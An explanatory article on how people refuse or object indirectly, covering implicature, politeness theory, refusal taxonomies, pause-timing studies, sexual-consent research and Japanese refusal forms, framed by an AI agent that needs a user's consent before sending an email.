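# Can language models recognise when a user is refusing or objecting indirectly?

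## What is an indirect refusal, and why do people use one?

An indirect refusal is an utterance or a silence meant to decline something without saying so. Someone who answers a dinner invitation with "I have an early start on Monday" has usually declined without saying "no". Similarly, a speaker making an indirect objection conveys disagreement or dissatisfaction without stating it. Linguists study both as part of pragmatics, the study of how people use and understand language in context. They treat refusing as a speech act, something a person does with an utterance, like requesting or offering, whatever the utterance's grammatical form.

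Indirect refusals now matter in practice for assistants (language models that answer a user in conversation), and more so for agents, which are assistants that can also send messages, buy things or run commands. Suppose an agent has drafted an email to a user's landlord about a broken boiler and asks whether to send it. The user answers, "Hmm, maybe, let me think about it." She may be refusing and hoping the subject won't come up again. She may be undecided, because she wants the boiler fixed but fears a quarrel. Or she may have mostly decided to send it but want an hour to reread the draft. Her answer fits all three readings, and in none of them has she agreed to send the email now.

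### Refusal, disagreement, dissatisfaction and missing consent

"The user objected" can describe four different situations. Suppose an assistant has drafted an email asking a user's landlord for repairs and has offered to send it. The user refuses a proposal if she turns down the offer. She disagrees with a claim if she believes the law gives the landlord a month to make repairs, not the two weeks stated in the draft. She is dissatisfied with an answer if she finds the draft too stiff, even though she accepts every fact in it and still wants to write to the landlord. She has not consented until she gives permission to send the email, whatever she thinks of the draft.

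Linguists have long distinguished refusing a proposal from disagreeing with a claim. *Topic Independent Identification of Agreement and Disagreement in Social Media Dialogue* (2017) summarises Laurence Horn's 1989 classification, which lists three ways of rejecting an assertion (denying it, contradicting it by inference, or denying something it presupposes) and reserves "refusal" for turning down an offer or proposal. In *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* (1996), Walker found 19 rejected assertions and 12 rejected proposals in 55 dialogues, and complained that earlier work had mainly explained how people recognise rejected assertions. Rejected proposals are plausibly harder to recognise. A claim and its denial cannot both be true, so a hearer can look for the contradiction. But "Shall I send it?" is neither true nor false, and the reply "he's on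 holiday this week" contradicts nothing until the hearer supplies further premises.

Consent differs from the other three because the agent starts without it. If the user has gone to make tea, or never saw the question, her silence doesn't express refusal, disagreement or dissatisfaction, but the agent still has no permission. Silence can also be a refusal, and Takahashi and Beebe, in *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English*, list it with hesitation, doing nothing and walking away among the ways people refuse. The two kinds of silence look the same in a chat window, but the agent doesn't need to tell them apart to know that it lacks permission. If a user has said "send it at six unless I tell you otherwise", that instruction gives permission, and her later silence leaves it in place.

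### From an exam to a no

The philosopher H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the classic account of how a hearer gets from what a speaker says to what the speaker means. It introduced the word implicature for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning and expects the hearer to infer. Grice assumes that conversation is normally a joint effort, in which people expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that moment. He called this the cooperative principle and placed four groups of maxims under it: quantity (give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more), quality (do not say what you believe false or cannot support), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, brief and orderly). Many implicatures arise when a speaker seems to break one of these maxims.

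Suppose Ana asks Ben whether he is coming to the party tonight, and Ben replies, "I have an exam tomorrow." Ana can reason as follows:

1. Ben has said only that he has an exam tomorrow, which is neither a yes nor a no.
2. On its literal meaning the reply has nothing to do with the party, so Ben seems to have broken the maxim of relation.
3. Ana has no reason to think that Ben has stopped cooperating.
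4. Both of them know that people study or sleep before an exam, and that parties get in the way of both.
5. The reply is relevant after all if Ben believes that the exam rules out the party.
6. Ben can expect Ana to see this, and he has done nothing to stop her from concluding it.
7. So Ben has conveyed "I am not coming to the party."

The inference depends mostly on step 4, which Ben never states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* discusses a nearly identical case, in which "I have to work" answers a question about a party, and notes that the same sentence would convey something quite different in answer to "What are you going to do today?" Shared knowledge can also reverse the interpretation. If Ben always goes out before an exam to calm his nerves, and Ana knows it, his reply may mean yes.

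A speaker can cancel an implicature, including an implied refusal, without self-contradiction. The woman who has to work can add "But I might be able to leave early", and then she has not declined. Implicatures are also often indeterminate. Grice conceded that several suppositions may each make a remark cooperative, and that the list of them may be open. Ben might mean that he is not coming, that he will come for an hour, or that he would like Ana to persuade him.

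One criticism of the theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the same pattern of reasoning "derives" many implicatures that no speaker intends, so it convinces mainly people who already know the answer. Another is that speakers also implicate things when they are not cooperating. A defendant who is asked whether he was in the bank can answer that he took his mother to the hospital that day, hoping to mislead the jury. Some philosophers therefore give custom a larger role. They think people learn common ways of implicating things from earlier speakers, much as they learn other social practices. That would help explain why "I'll think about it" can be a refusal in one community and a plain promise in another, since general reasoning about relevance would not reveal the local habit.

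In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) objects that Gricean theory relies on assumptions about human speakers that don't suit predictive systems such as language models well, and prefers probabilistic models of interpretation. The objection has less force if the seven steps are used only to check an interpretation. Grice allowed that a hearer may grasp an implicature intuitively, provided that an argument could replace the intuition, so the steps can be a useful check whether or not a brain or a network ever follows them.

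### Face, and the price of a plain no

None of this explains why Ben does not just say "No", which would be shorter and clearer. Grice mentioned "Be polite" as a maxim of another kind and set it aside. The best-known theory of politeness, by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, is based on face, an idea that goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman. Face is a person's claim to be respected and not imposed upon. Truman State University's *Power & Solidarity* describes its two sides as the need to be part of the group (positive face) and the need to be independent (negative face).

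Salazar Campillo, Safont-Jordà and Codina-Espurz (2009) explain in *Refusal Strategies* that refusals threaten the hearer's negative face because they get in the way of what the hearer wanted to do. For example, a manager whose employee refuses to stay late has to change the plan. Turning down an invitation can also hurt positive face, since the host may conclude that the guest does not enjoy their company.

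Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers estimate how threatening an act is by adding up three things:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the threat, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition as rated by their culture. For a refusal, R is roughly how much the "no" burdens the hearer. As W rises, the speaker moves from a bare statement to friendly or apologetic wording, then to a hint. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's page on politeness notes that when W is highest, the speaker may decide not to perform the act at all. For a refusal, that means going along with something unwanted.

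The same refusal, declining to come over on Sunday, can be worded differently depending on social distance (D), the other person's power (P) and the size of the imposition (R), which add up to a total weight (W). University of Oregon's *Solidarity (Social Distance), Severity (Rank of Imposition) and Power* treats all three as sliding scales with no natural units, so the ratings here, from 1 to 5, are only illustrative. When an old friend suggests pizza, D, P and R are each 1, W is 3, and "No, I'm wiped out" will do. When the head of the firm, whom the speaker barely knows, wants all the senior staff at a party at home, D is 4, P is 5, R is 4, and W is 13. The speaker says, "How kind of you. I'll have to see what we have on that weekend," which declines the invitation without saying so. If the old friend has instead spent two days cooking for a birthday, only R changes, rising to 4. W becomes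 6, and the speaker adds an apology and a reason.

The theory has drawn heavy criticism. Salazar Campillo and colleagues report complaints that it is ethnocentric and ties wording too rigidly to situation, though they keep it as a useful tool. *Toward a Performative Understanding of Politeness* (Rudick and Dick McGeough, 2019) reviews challenges to three of its foundations: the role it gives to speakers' intentions, its use of Grice's cooperative principle, and its borrowing from Goffman. The theory also predicts, awkwardly, that users should refuse an assistant bluntly, because software has no power over them and, on most views, no face to lose, so W should be close to zero. The user with the broken boiler may have reasons for being indirect that the formula leaves out, such as habit or a wish to put off an unpleasant decision.

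### What refusals are made of

Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz published the most widely used classification of refusals in 1990. They used a discourse completion test, a questionnaire that describes a situation and asks people to write what they would say. Sadler and Eröz, who reused the test in *I Refuse You!*, describe twelve situations that cover requests, invitations, offers and suggestions, with the refuser below, level with or above the other person in status. The original study had 60 participants: 20 Japanese writing in Japanese, 20 Japanese writing in English and 20 Americans. The researchers divided each refusal into parts. For example, a guest who writes "I'm sorry", mentions theatre tickets for that night and suggests coming by later for a drink has used three parts: regret, excuse and alternative.

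| Part | Example in the classification | A possible reply to "Shall I send the email?" |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | "I'm sorry …" | "Oh, sorry, I feel bad about this one." |
| Excuse | "I have a headache." | "He's away until Monday." |
| Alternative | "I'd rather …" | "I'd rather ring him." |
| Postponement | "I'll think about it." | "Let me sleep on it." |
| Hedge | "Gee, I don't know." | "I'm not sure this is the moment." |
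| Avoidance | A joke, a change of topic, silence | "How long do boilers last, anyway?" |

The original scheme classes postponement and hedging as kinds of avoidance. Its list of indirect refusals also includes wishes ("I wish I could help you"), promises for next time, statements of principle, attempts to talk the other person out of the idea, and acceptances so vague or unenthusiastic that they function as refusals. It counts "No", "I can't" and "I refuse" as direct refusals.

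The classification also includes adjuncts: thanks, sympathy, fillers such as "well", and positive remarks such as "I'd love to". An adjunct cannot express a refusal by itself. Positive adjuncts tend to come early, so a hearer who relies on the opening alone could mistake a refusal for acceptance. Takahashi and Beebe found that Americans declining an invitation to the boss's party typically opened with something like "That sounds wonderful", then expressed regret, and then gave an excuse.

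Most refusals by the ten Americans whom Sadler and Eröz tested (70.8%) contained an excuse or explanation, 23.3% contained an expression of regret, and nobody wrote "I refuse". People may refuse more plainly in real conversation. Salazar Campillo and colleagues describe a study by Turnbull and Saxton of 70 telephone refusals by students who had been asked to take part in an experiment with electric shocks. About 44% of the refusals were of the "I can't" type, 33% named an obstacle such as work, and 9% were a "No" or "I don't think so".

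The questionnaire results fit Brown and Levinson's formula only loosely. The five American men in Sadler and Eröz's sample expressed regret once when refusing a boss who wanted them to stay late, and three times when refusing an employee who wanted a raise. Power alone would predict more regret toward the boss. The formula could still fit if losing a raise hurts more than losing an evening's help, but that explanation chooses R, the formula's term for the seriousness of the imposition, to match the data. The sample of five men is also very small.

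On this classification, the boiler reply contains a filler ("hmm"), a hedge ("maybe") and a postponement ("let me think about it"). This doesn't establish that the user has refused, because someone who is undecided would use the same words. Takahashi and Beebe designed each blank in the questionnaire so that only a refusal would fit. The results therefore show what people write when they are refusing, but not how often people who write "I'll think about it" are refusing.

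### Deniability

This ambiguity helps both people. HEC Paris' *Supports politeness and face saving* (2023) notes that a hint leaves the speaker with deniability because the listener supplies the interpretation. Ben never said he would not come, so if Ana takes offence, he can say that he only mentioned an exam. Ana can answer "good luck with it", and neither of them has to treat the invitation as a failure. The questionnaire includes similar replies after the blank for the refusal. The salesman says "Perhaps another time", and the student who wanted a different kind of lesson says "O.K., it was only a suggestion."

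The same property makes errors likely in both directions. A missed refusal is one the hearer takes for agreement or a neutral remark, whether from ignorance or because a yes is more convenient. The literal words will always support that reading. Over-reading means finding a refusal or objection that the speaker did not intend. Sadler and Eröz describe a guest whose custom is to decline food twice before accepting. Both sides are supposed to know that such a ritual refusal is not final. The American host does not know this and stops offering, so the guest goes home hungry.

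Deniability also depends on the hearer being willing to let the matter drop. Ana can do that without deciding exactly what Ben meant. If an agent takes "maybe" as permission and sends the email, the user has to say openly what she had been trying not to say, to the agent and perhaps to the landlord.

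## Do people understand a refusal that never says no?

Questionnaire answers can't show whether the other person would have understood the refusal. The best evidence on that comes from conversation analysts, who record real conversations and transcribe them in detail, including breaths, false starts and silences timed to a tenth of a second. They judge how a listener understood a remark by what the listener did next.

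### A quick yes and a slow no

In ordinary talk, people tend to accept quickly and refuse slowly. Kitzinger and Frith (1999), in *Just say no?*, reprint typical examples from earlier research. In one, a person suggests a visit, and the other says "I would like to" before the first has finished speaking. In another, Mark invites Jane to dinner on Saturday. She is silent for 0.4 seconds and then says, "Well, it'd be great but we promised Carol already." Her refusal has the four usual features: a delay, a preface ("well"), a palliative that softens the refusal ("it'd be great") and an account, or explanation ("we promised Carol already"). Like most people who refuse, Jane says that she can't come, not that she doesn't want to, so Mark has no reason to feel slighted.

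Conversation analysts call quick, plain responses preferred and delayed, cushioned ones dispreferred. Anita Pomerantz described the same contrast between agreeing and disagreeing with an opinion. The terms refer to how people build their replies, not what they privately want, so a guest who dreads a party may still give a preferred response by accepting promptly. The usual explanation is that a delay protects face by giving the other person time to withdraw or change the proposal before anyone has turned it down.

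Inviters often use that time to revise their offer. Davidson (1984), in *Subsequent versions of invitations, offers, requests, and proposals*, studied the revisions people make after a silence or a weak reply. One speaker tells two people that they can both stay, hears nothing for 0.4 seconds, and adds that there is plenty of room. In another recording that Kitzinger and Frith reprint, a caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, waits two seconds, and then supplies the answer, "Probably not."

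These inviters noticed that the other person had not accepted. Kitzinger and Frith acknowledge that recordings cannot show whether the inviters correctly identified that person's intention. Some kept trying even after they noticed. The host who mentions the spare room has guessed at an obstacle and is trying to remove it, which is kind if the guests were worried about space but unwelcome if they wanted to go home.

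### How much a pause reveals

Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, used video recordings of everyday conversation to measure the gap between yes/no questions and their answers in ten languages, from major world languages to those of small indigenous communities. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, according to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were quickest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers slowest, at 469. Confirmations came faster than disconfirmations, and Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, note that this difference was statistically significant in seven of the ten languages.

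Stivers and colleagues suspect that people are so sensitive to tempo that small differences between languages seem fundamental. But some communities pause for much longer. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that about half the silences in recordings of Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, lasted more than 0.9 seconds. A visitor who took every such pause for reluctance would often see reluctance where there was none. The title of *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* suggests that the relationship between speakers matters too.

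Kitzinger and Frith cite the view that a silence as short as 200 milliseconds can signal a coming refusal. That threshold looks too low, because English speakers in a ten-language sample took 236 milliseconds on average to give any answer (Levinson and Torreira, 2015, *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*). Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, examined 195 acceptances and refusals in telephone calls and found no systematic difference in timing between the most common cases of each. Refusals clearly outnumbered acceptances only after gaps of 700 milliseconds or more.

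Bögels and colleagues report that 37% of the responses in that study were refusals and 63% were acceptances, but that after a gap of 700 milliseconds about two-thirds were refusals. A long pause therefore raises the odds of a refusal from 0.59 (37 divided by 63) to about 2, a factor of roughly 3.4. That is a useful clue, but a listener who treated every long pause as a no would still be wrong about one time in three.

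Listeners do seem to treat a silence before a reply as a sign of reluctance. Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011), in *Judgments concerning the valence of inter-turn silence*, tested native speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese in their home countries. The participants heard versions of a telephone conversation between friends, with a silence of 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds before the reply, and rated how willing the person replying was to grant a request or agree with an opinion. All three groups gave lower ratings after longer silences. The groups also differed in their average ratings, so they probably had different expectations of agreement.

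*Silence Also Speaks* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested six shorter gaps before a reply, from 200 to 950 milliseconds, with 48 Mandarin speakers in each of three experiments. When the reply was "okay", ratings of the speaker's willingness fell clearly only between 650 and 800 milliseconds, close to where refusals become common in real calls. A late "not okay" also sounded less determined, perhaps because listeners thought the speaker was torn.

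Bögels and colleagues looked for these expectations in brain activity. They took 120 invitations, offers, requests and proposals from Dutch telephone calls, spliced in a plain "yes" or "no" after a pause of 300 or 1,000 milliseconds, and recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 32 listeners. Their main measure was the N400, a wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins and is larger when the word fits its context badly. After the short pause, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes". After the long pause the difference disappeared but did not reverse, so listeners had stopped expecting a yes but had not begun to expect a no. The listeners were overhearing strangers, and the refusals came without the usual excuses, so the effects might be stronger in someone waiting for an answer to their own invitation.

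Vague wording can leave listeners just as uncertain. In their third experiment, Yu and colleagues used the reply *zaishuo*, roughly "let's talk about it later", which linguists often describe as a polite Chinese refusal. Participants classed it as an acceptance in about 53% of trials and a refusal in 47%, and a long delay made them only slightly more likely to choose refusal. They had only overheard a phone call, and a friend of the speaker might have done better. Still, a language model that failed to label the phrase a refusal in the same test would be doing no worse than native speakers.

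### What typing removes

An assistant in a typed chat usually receives a finished message with no record of how long the user hesitated. Even with the timing, a forty-second gap could mean reluctance, slow typing or an interruption. Typed text also lacks the sharp in-breath and the flat tone, though models that process speech may recover some of this. It doesn't show the user's face either, which people also use to predict an answer (Emmendorfer and Holler, 2025, *Facial signals shape predictions about the nature of upcoming conversational responses*). A host can improve an invitation while the guest is still hesitating, but an assistant has normally sent its whole proposal before the user reacts.

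Users can still refuse indirectly in text by typing a compliment, an excuse or a half-hearted yes. They can also type openings such as "well" or the French "ben", which *Multimodal Assemblies for Prefacing a Dispreferred Response* lists among the signs that something unwelcome is coming. Typed hesitation may even be more deliberate than spoken hesitation, because someone who types "hmm" has had the chance to delete it.

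### "Mm" as an answer to advice

Some refusals consist only of a brief acknowledgement. In *Dilemmas of Advice* (1992), John Heritage and Sue Sefi studied recordings of British health visitors, nurses who visit families with new babies. A mother who welcomed advice might answer "oh right", treating it as news. Heritage and Sefi called it passive resistance when a mother said only "mm" or "yeah", which acknowledged the advice without committing her to follow it.

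Tanya Stivers found something similar in American consultations about children with coughs and colds (*Parent Resistance to Physicians' Treatment Recommendations*, 2005). Doctors treated a recommendation as unsettled until the parent accepted it. If a parent stayed silent or said "mm hm", the doctor might explain the reasons again or offer a different treatment.

The doctors had good reason to notice, since parents would be giving the medicine at home. A mother who says "mm hm" may intend to ignore the advice, or she may have known it already and not want to sound ignorant. Either way, she has not yet agreed to anything, and neither has a user who answers an agent's long plan with "I see".

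### Refusing sex

The most contested research on indirect refusals concerns sex. Many rape-prevention courses taught young women to "just say no", clearly and without giving reasons. Kitzinger and Frith thought this was poor advice, because people rarely refuse anything that way. They held focus groups with 58 female school and university students and heard few accounts of plain refusals. Instead, the women described saying that they weren't ready yet, felt ill, or liked the man only as a friend. One said of a flat no, "It's not rude, but it's the same sort of feeling."

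The women offered many of the excuses as ones a man would accept, whether or not they were true. Pretending to have a period was popular because a boyfriend could hardly blame them for it. A man who responded to a "headache" by fetching a painkiller would have taken the word literally and missed the refusal.

Kitzinger and Frith argue that men use the same delays, compliments and excuses to get out of dinners and favours, so a man who says he didn't understand "maybe later" is claiming not to understand a kind of refusal he uses himself. They had no male participants, so they could only infer this. O'Byrne, Rapley and Hansen (2006), in *'You couldn't say "No", Could you?'*, held two focus groups with young men and found that they readily recognised refusals without the word "no", including very subtle non-verbal ones. According to Gray's *What constitutes a 'reasonable belief' in consent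 to sex?*, a further analysis by the same researchers in 2008 found that the men, despite understanding such refusals, jointly built up claims "not to know" what a woman's refusal looks like and used them to excuse sexual aggression.

### Failing to understand, or declining to heed

According to the opposing view, the miscommunication model, men and women signal differently, so some men sincerely mistake reluctance for consent. O'Byrne and colleagues attribute this model to the linguist Deborah Tannen.

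Kitzinger and Frith's best reply is that everyone practises recognising indirect refusals from childhood. They cite a study by Wootton of more than 100 requests by four-year-olds in Aberdeen, whose parents often refused without saying "no". Men who grew up with such refusals are unlikely to lose the ability to recognise them only when they want sex. Clearer wording doesn't always help. When a "no means no" campaign came to Queen's University in Canada, nine male students responded with posters that mocked or threatened women who refuse, so they evidently understood the word.

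Defenders of the miscommunication model can answer that the cues are weak, as the timing studies and the divided response to *zaishuo* suggest. Refusals may also be harder to recognise in sex than in replies to a dinner invitation. Kitzinger and Frith knew of no research that had recorded real sexual acceptances or refusals, and they concede that people often agree to sex without words. A host may notice a refusal because the guest doesn't give a prompt, cheerful yes, but that yes may be missing from consensual sex too. Kitzinger and Frith also cite surveys in which about 40% of female American undergraduates said they had told a date no when they fully intended to have sex. That figure is probably too high, because Charlene Muehlenhard, who had led some of the surveys, later found that many respondents misunderstood the question.

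People can fail to understand an indirect refusal even when they have no motive to ignore it. *The contributions of proficiency, exposure, and working memory capacity* compared 58 Spanish-English bilinguals listening in their second language with 38 native English speakers. The bilinguals, who had to decode a second language while working out the hint, generally did worse. They were quicker and more accurate with direct statements than with opinions that speakers only hinted at, and most indirect acceptances and refusals fell in between. Those with better English drew better inferences, and a larger working memory helped with some items.

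Focus groups are poorly suited to deciding between the two explanations. Kitzinger and Frith decline to give percentages because participants adapt what they say to one another. One woman called a direct no simple and effective, but later said that it didn't seem right to say no. Participants were also talking about refusals, not making or receiving them. A man who can interpret a hint in front of a researcher may do worse after several drinks, or may stop looking for hints once he hopes for a yes. In the second case, misunderstanding and unwillingness are hard to separate, because he has become careless about finding out what the other person wants.

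Two people who grew up in the same community are still unlikely to misunderstand each other's indirect refusals because they don't know the convention, since the men in these studies could describe and use it. A sincere mistake about one particular reply is much more plausible.

### Reasonable belief in consent

In *DPP v Morgan* (1975), the House of Lords held that a man who honestly believed a woman was consenting was not guilty of rape, even if his belief was unreasonable. In England and Wales, the Sexual Offences Act 2003 now requires the belief to be reasonable. Jurors judge this by considering all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to find out whether she consented.

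Gray points out that the Act gives jurors little further guidance, so their own ideas about refusal matter. She interviewed 18 students at a London university, 14 of them women. They mostly distinguished interest from consent. One said that a woman's behaviour in a club might show "that she may be interested, but it doesn't say yes". But they expected other people, especially men, to read more into flirting. They also often blamed a woman for getting drunk, though they avoided directly blaming her for the rape.

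This is partly why Kitzinger and Frith object to teaching women that they must refuse with an explicit "no". A defendant can use the same standard to argue that a less explicit refusal left room for doubt. They cite research by Susan Ehrlich on sexual assault tribunals, where defendants used the idea of miscommunication to portray the women accusing them as poor communicators.

Canadian law leaves less room for that defence. In *R v Ewanchuk* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a belief that silence, passivity or ambiguous conduct amounts to consent is a mistake of law and provides no defence. A defendant who really did miss an indirect refusal must still point to words or conduct that he took as the complainant's agreement.

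## How do Japanese speakers refuse, and does "high-context culture" explain it?

A Japanese colleague invited to dinner on Saturday may reply 土曜日はちょっと… (*doyōbi wa chotto…*), "Saturday is a little…", and stop there. The unsaid part is usually something like 都合が悪い (*tsugō ga warui*, "inconvenient"), and most native speakers take the reply as a no. The particle *wa* can also set Saturday apart from other days, so the colleague may still be open to dinner on Sunday.

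Several other common replies can refuse without a "no", and each has an innocent use as well.

| Form | Literal meaning | What it can convey | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ちょっと… (*chotto…*) | "A little…" | "That doesn't suit me." | A softener, as in ちょっと行ってみたい (*chotto itte mitai*), "I'd quite like to go" |
| 検討します (*kentō shimasu*) | "We will consider it." | "We aren't going to do it." | The company will discuss it next week |
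| 難しいです (*muzukashii desu*) | "It is difficult." | "It can't be done." | The task is hard but possible |
| 用事がありまして… (*yōji ga arimashite…*) | "I have something to do, and…" | "I'm not coming." | The speaker has an errand and could come later |
| Silence, or そうですね… (*sō desu ne…*) | "Well, let me see…" | Reluctance | The speaker is thinking |
| はい (*hai*) | "Yes" | "I'm listening." | Agreement |

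*Muzukashii* ("difficult") translates badly because English speakers can take "difficult" as an invitation to help. A customer who hears that an earlier delivery date "would be difficult" may offer to pay for extra staff, not realising that the supplier has already declined. *Kentō shimasu* ("we will consider it") is harder to interpret, because companies do consider proposals and a junior employee may have no authority to answer. A date for the decision, or the name of the person who will make it, suggests that the speaker means the phrase literally.

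*Hai*, by contrast, isn't a refusal. A customer may say it after every clause of a sales pitch, as an English speaker says "mm-hm" on the telephone, and then buy nothing. In answer to a complete question it usually means yes, but in answer to a negative question it confirms the negative, so someone who answers *hai* to 行かないんですか (*ikanai n desu ka*, "aren't you going?") means that they aren't going.

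Of the ways of refusing that are considered typically Japanese, silence is the least distinctive. Japanese speakers answered fastest in the ten-language study of turn-taking, and American and Italian listeners, like Japanese ones, heard reluctance in a long pause.

### Waiting for the verb

Japanese normally puts the verb at the end of the sentence and attaches the negation to it. パーティーに行きます (*pātī ni ikimasu*) means "I'm going to the party" and パーティーに行きません (*pātī ni ikimasen*) means "I'm not going to the party". The two sentences are identical until the last syllable of the verb.

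A longer reply can change direction more than once. In 行きたいと思っていたんですが… (*ikitai to omotte ita n desu ga…*), the listener first hears "want to go", then "had been thinking", then "but". Acceptance seems likely after the first word and less likely after the past tense. The speaker can stop after "but" because the listener can guess the rest.

This order makes interpreting harder. The American Translators Association's *ATA59 JLD Session Summary 1* (2018) notes that Japanese speakers usually begin with reasons and reach the main point at the end. A consecutive interpreter waits for the speaker to pause and can then rearrange the message, but a simultaneous interpreter has to start translating the reasons without knowing what they are reasons for.

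In *A Study of Refusal Expressions in Asian Languages*, Candy asked whether grammar also affects the order of a whole refusal. Native speakers of Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino wrote replies to a request from a stranger, acquaintance, friend or best friend to volunteer at a charity event. Speakers of head-final languages such as Japanese, where the verb follows its object, tended to give reasons and apologies before refusing, while speakers of head-initial languages, where the verb comes before its object, tended to refuse first. But speakers of all six languages tended to refuse strangers before explaining, so grammar can't be the only influence.

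Japanese listeners can suspect a refusal before they hear the verb. When Takahashi and Beebe asked people to decline dinner at a friend's house, the Japanese typically began with an apology, followed immediately by an excuse. The Americans began by saying something positive about the invitation. A listener who heard only the opening words would find the Japanese refusal easier to recognise.

### Refusing a boss, refusing a friend

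Takahashi and Beebe's 1987 study used the same type of questionnaire as the 1990 study by Beebe and colleagues, with twelve situations and 80 participants. Twenty Japanese wrote in Japanese, while 20 Americans and 40 Japanese learners of English, the latter in four groups of ten, wrote in English. The table shows how many times, on average, each person used each type of expression across all twelve refusals.

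| Type of expression | Japanese writing Japanese | Japanese writing English (range of four groups) | Americans writing English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("No", "I can't") | 2.1 | 2.3–6.0 | 4.1 |
| Avoidance (including postponing and hedging) | 4.3 | 0.5–1.4 | 1.5 |
| Regret or apology | 4.4 | 2.3–4.5 | 3.1 |
| Excuse | 9.9 | 7.7–9.2 | 9.5 |
| Alternative | 1.9 | 0.9–1.8 | 0.8 |

The Japanese and the Americans gave excuses about equally often, though the researchers found Japanese excuses much less specific. The two groups differed most clearly in avoidance, which was nearly three times as common in Japanese. Even so, the average Japanese writer used about two direct expressions in twelve refusals.

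The middle column makes these figures hard to explain by national character, because Japanese people writing in English used no more avoidance than Americans did. However, they were not the same people who wrote in Japanese, and some may not have known enough English to be evasive. The least proficient group reached 6.0 direct expressions by writing "I can't" very often.

Limited vocabulary is a less convincing explanation for the students in a more recent study. In *Refusals in Japanese and Spanish*, Pedrosa García (2024) gave the twelve situations to 18 native speakers of Japanese, 18 native speakers of Spanish and 18 Japanese students with advanced Spanish. Direct expressions made up 8.6% of the parts of refusals in Japanese, 24.2% in native Spanish and 21.1% in the Spanish written by the Japanese students. The students kept some Japanese habits, including more excuses and more avoidance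 than the Spaniards used. Pedrosa García calls the difference between the native groups significant, but the reported *t* value of 0.67 is far too small to support that, so the counts are better evidence than the test.

Rank changes Japanese refusals too. Takahashi and Beebe report that in the 1990 study, Japanese participants, speaking either Japanese or English, expressed regret more often than Americans to people of higher status and less often to people of lower status. In the 1987 study, Japanese participants turning down an employee's request for a raise typically began with a kind word, such as "I understand your situation". No American expressed that sort of empathy in any of the twelve situations. When a cleaning woman offered to pay for a vase she had broken, Japanese participants tended to tell her not to worry, add a reflection such as "Things with shapes eventually break", and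 then repeat that she shouldn't worry.

Henstock found a sharper contrast in *Refusals*, using a questionnaire of seventeen situations. Japanese participants used deferential wording with superiors but blunt, friendly language with equals and juniors, while Americans were deferential to everyone. On that evidence, an American might turn down an old friend more cautiously than a Japanese person would, since the latter could simply say 無理 (*muri*, "impossible").

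Learners of Japanese often don't adjust their refusals to the person they are refusing. In a 1997 thesis, *A study of the Speech Act of Refusals*, Noguchi compared native speakers and learners in nine situations, counting *chotto*, unfinished sentences and honorifics. Native speakers chose their wording according to the other person's status, which learners didn't do consistently. Noguchi attributed some of the differences to classroom teaching and to stereotypes about how Japanese people talk. Most of Henstock's learners likewise used polite, indirect forms whatever the situation. They had apparently learned that Japanese people are indirect, but not that this depends on whom they are talking to.

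### What the questionnaires leave out

Discourse completion tests are good for comparisons like these because the researcher can give people in two countries the same boss, party and reason to refuse, then change only the boss's rank. The answers show what people think is a suitable refusal.

Written role plays are less reliable as a record of what people do. Nobody replies to the person filling in the form, so the whole refusal has to fit into one turn. In conversation, someone who says "Saturday is a little…" can expect the host to help complete the refusal by replying "Oh, you're busy, then". On paper, some people may therefore finish a sentence they would have left unfinished in speech, and few are likely to note where they would have stayed silent. Takahashi and Beebe list their reliance on written role play among the study's limitations.

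Ebsworth and Kodama (2011), in *The pragmatics of refusals in English and Japanese*, studied refusals in role-plays where the other person could reply. Eight pairs of Japanese women and eight pairs of American women acted out the refusal of a request in their own language, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. In both languages the refusal took several turns, with many fillers and hedges. The Japanese speakers used more sentence fragments and often implied the refusal by postponing an answer. The Americans often proposed another plan, and talked in the interviews about the importance of honesty.

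The Japanese informants found some American refusals impolite, and the Americans thought postponement was a problem. An American waiting for a decision next week may later feel deceived, while the Japanese speaker may think she had already refused.

Sixteen pairs acting out one kind of refusal can't support precise comparisons. The finding that Americans often proposed alternatives also seems to conflict with Takahashi and Beebe's counts, in which the Japanese proposed more. The difference may come from the choice of request, or from having a live partner who keeps asking.

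Role plays, like questionnaires, can't show how often *kentō shimasu* means no. To find out, someone would have to collect real proposals that received this answer and check what happened to them.

### Strategy or social position?

Two Japanese linguists, Yoshiko Matsumoto in 1988 and Sachiko Ide in 1989, argued that Brown and Levinson's formula makes politeness sound too much like an individual's plan. In their view, Japanese speakers mostly choose polite forms by recognising where they stand in relation to others. Ide called this *wakimae* (弁え), usually translated as "discernment".

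Their best evidence comes from sentences that threaten nobody. "Today is Saturday" can be 今日は土曜日だ (*kyō wa doyōbi da*), 土曜日です (*doyōbi desu*) or 土曜日でございます (*doyōbi de gozaimasu*), from plain to very formal. A speaker has to choose one, and the choice reflects their relationship with the listener even though they are asking for nothing. Matsumoto also pointed to よろしくお願いします (*yoroshiku onegai shimasu*), which people say when they first meet. It is literally a request for the other person's goodwill. Brown and Levinson treat requests as impositions, yet leaving this one out would be rude.

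Defenders of Brown and Levinson can reasonably reply that the formula already includes social distance and power, so it can predict very formal language between a clerk and a company president whatever the topic. Japanese speakers also switch between plain and polite endings within one conversation, for instance to sound warmer or show annoyance, which looks more like strategy than obedience to a rule. Ide accepted that speakers of every language use both discernment and strategy, but argued that discernment matters more in Japanese.

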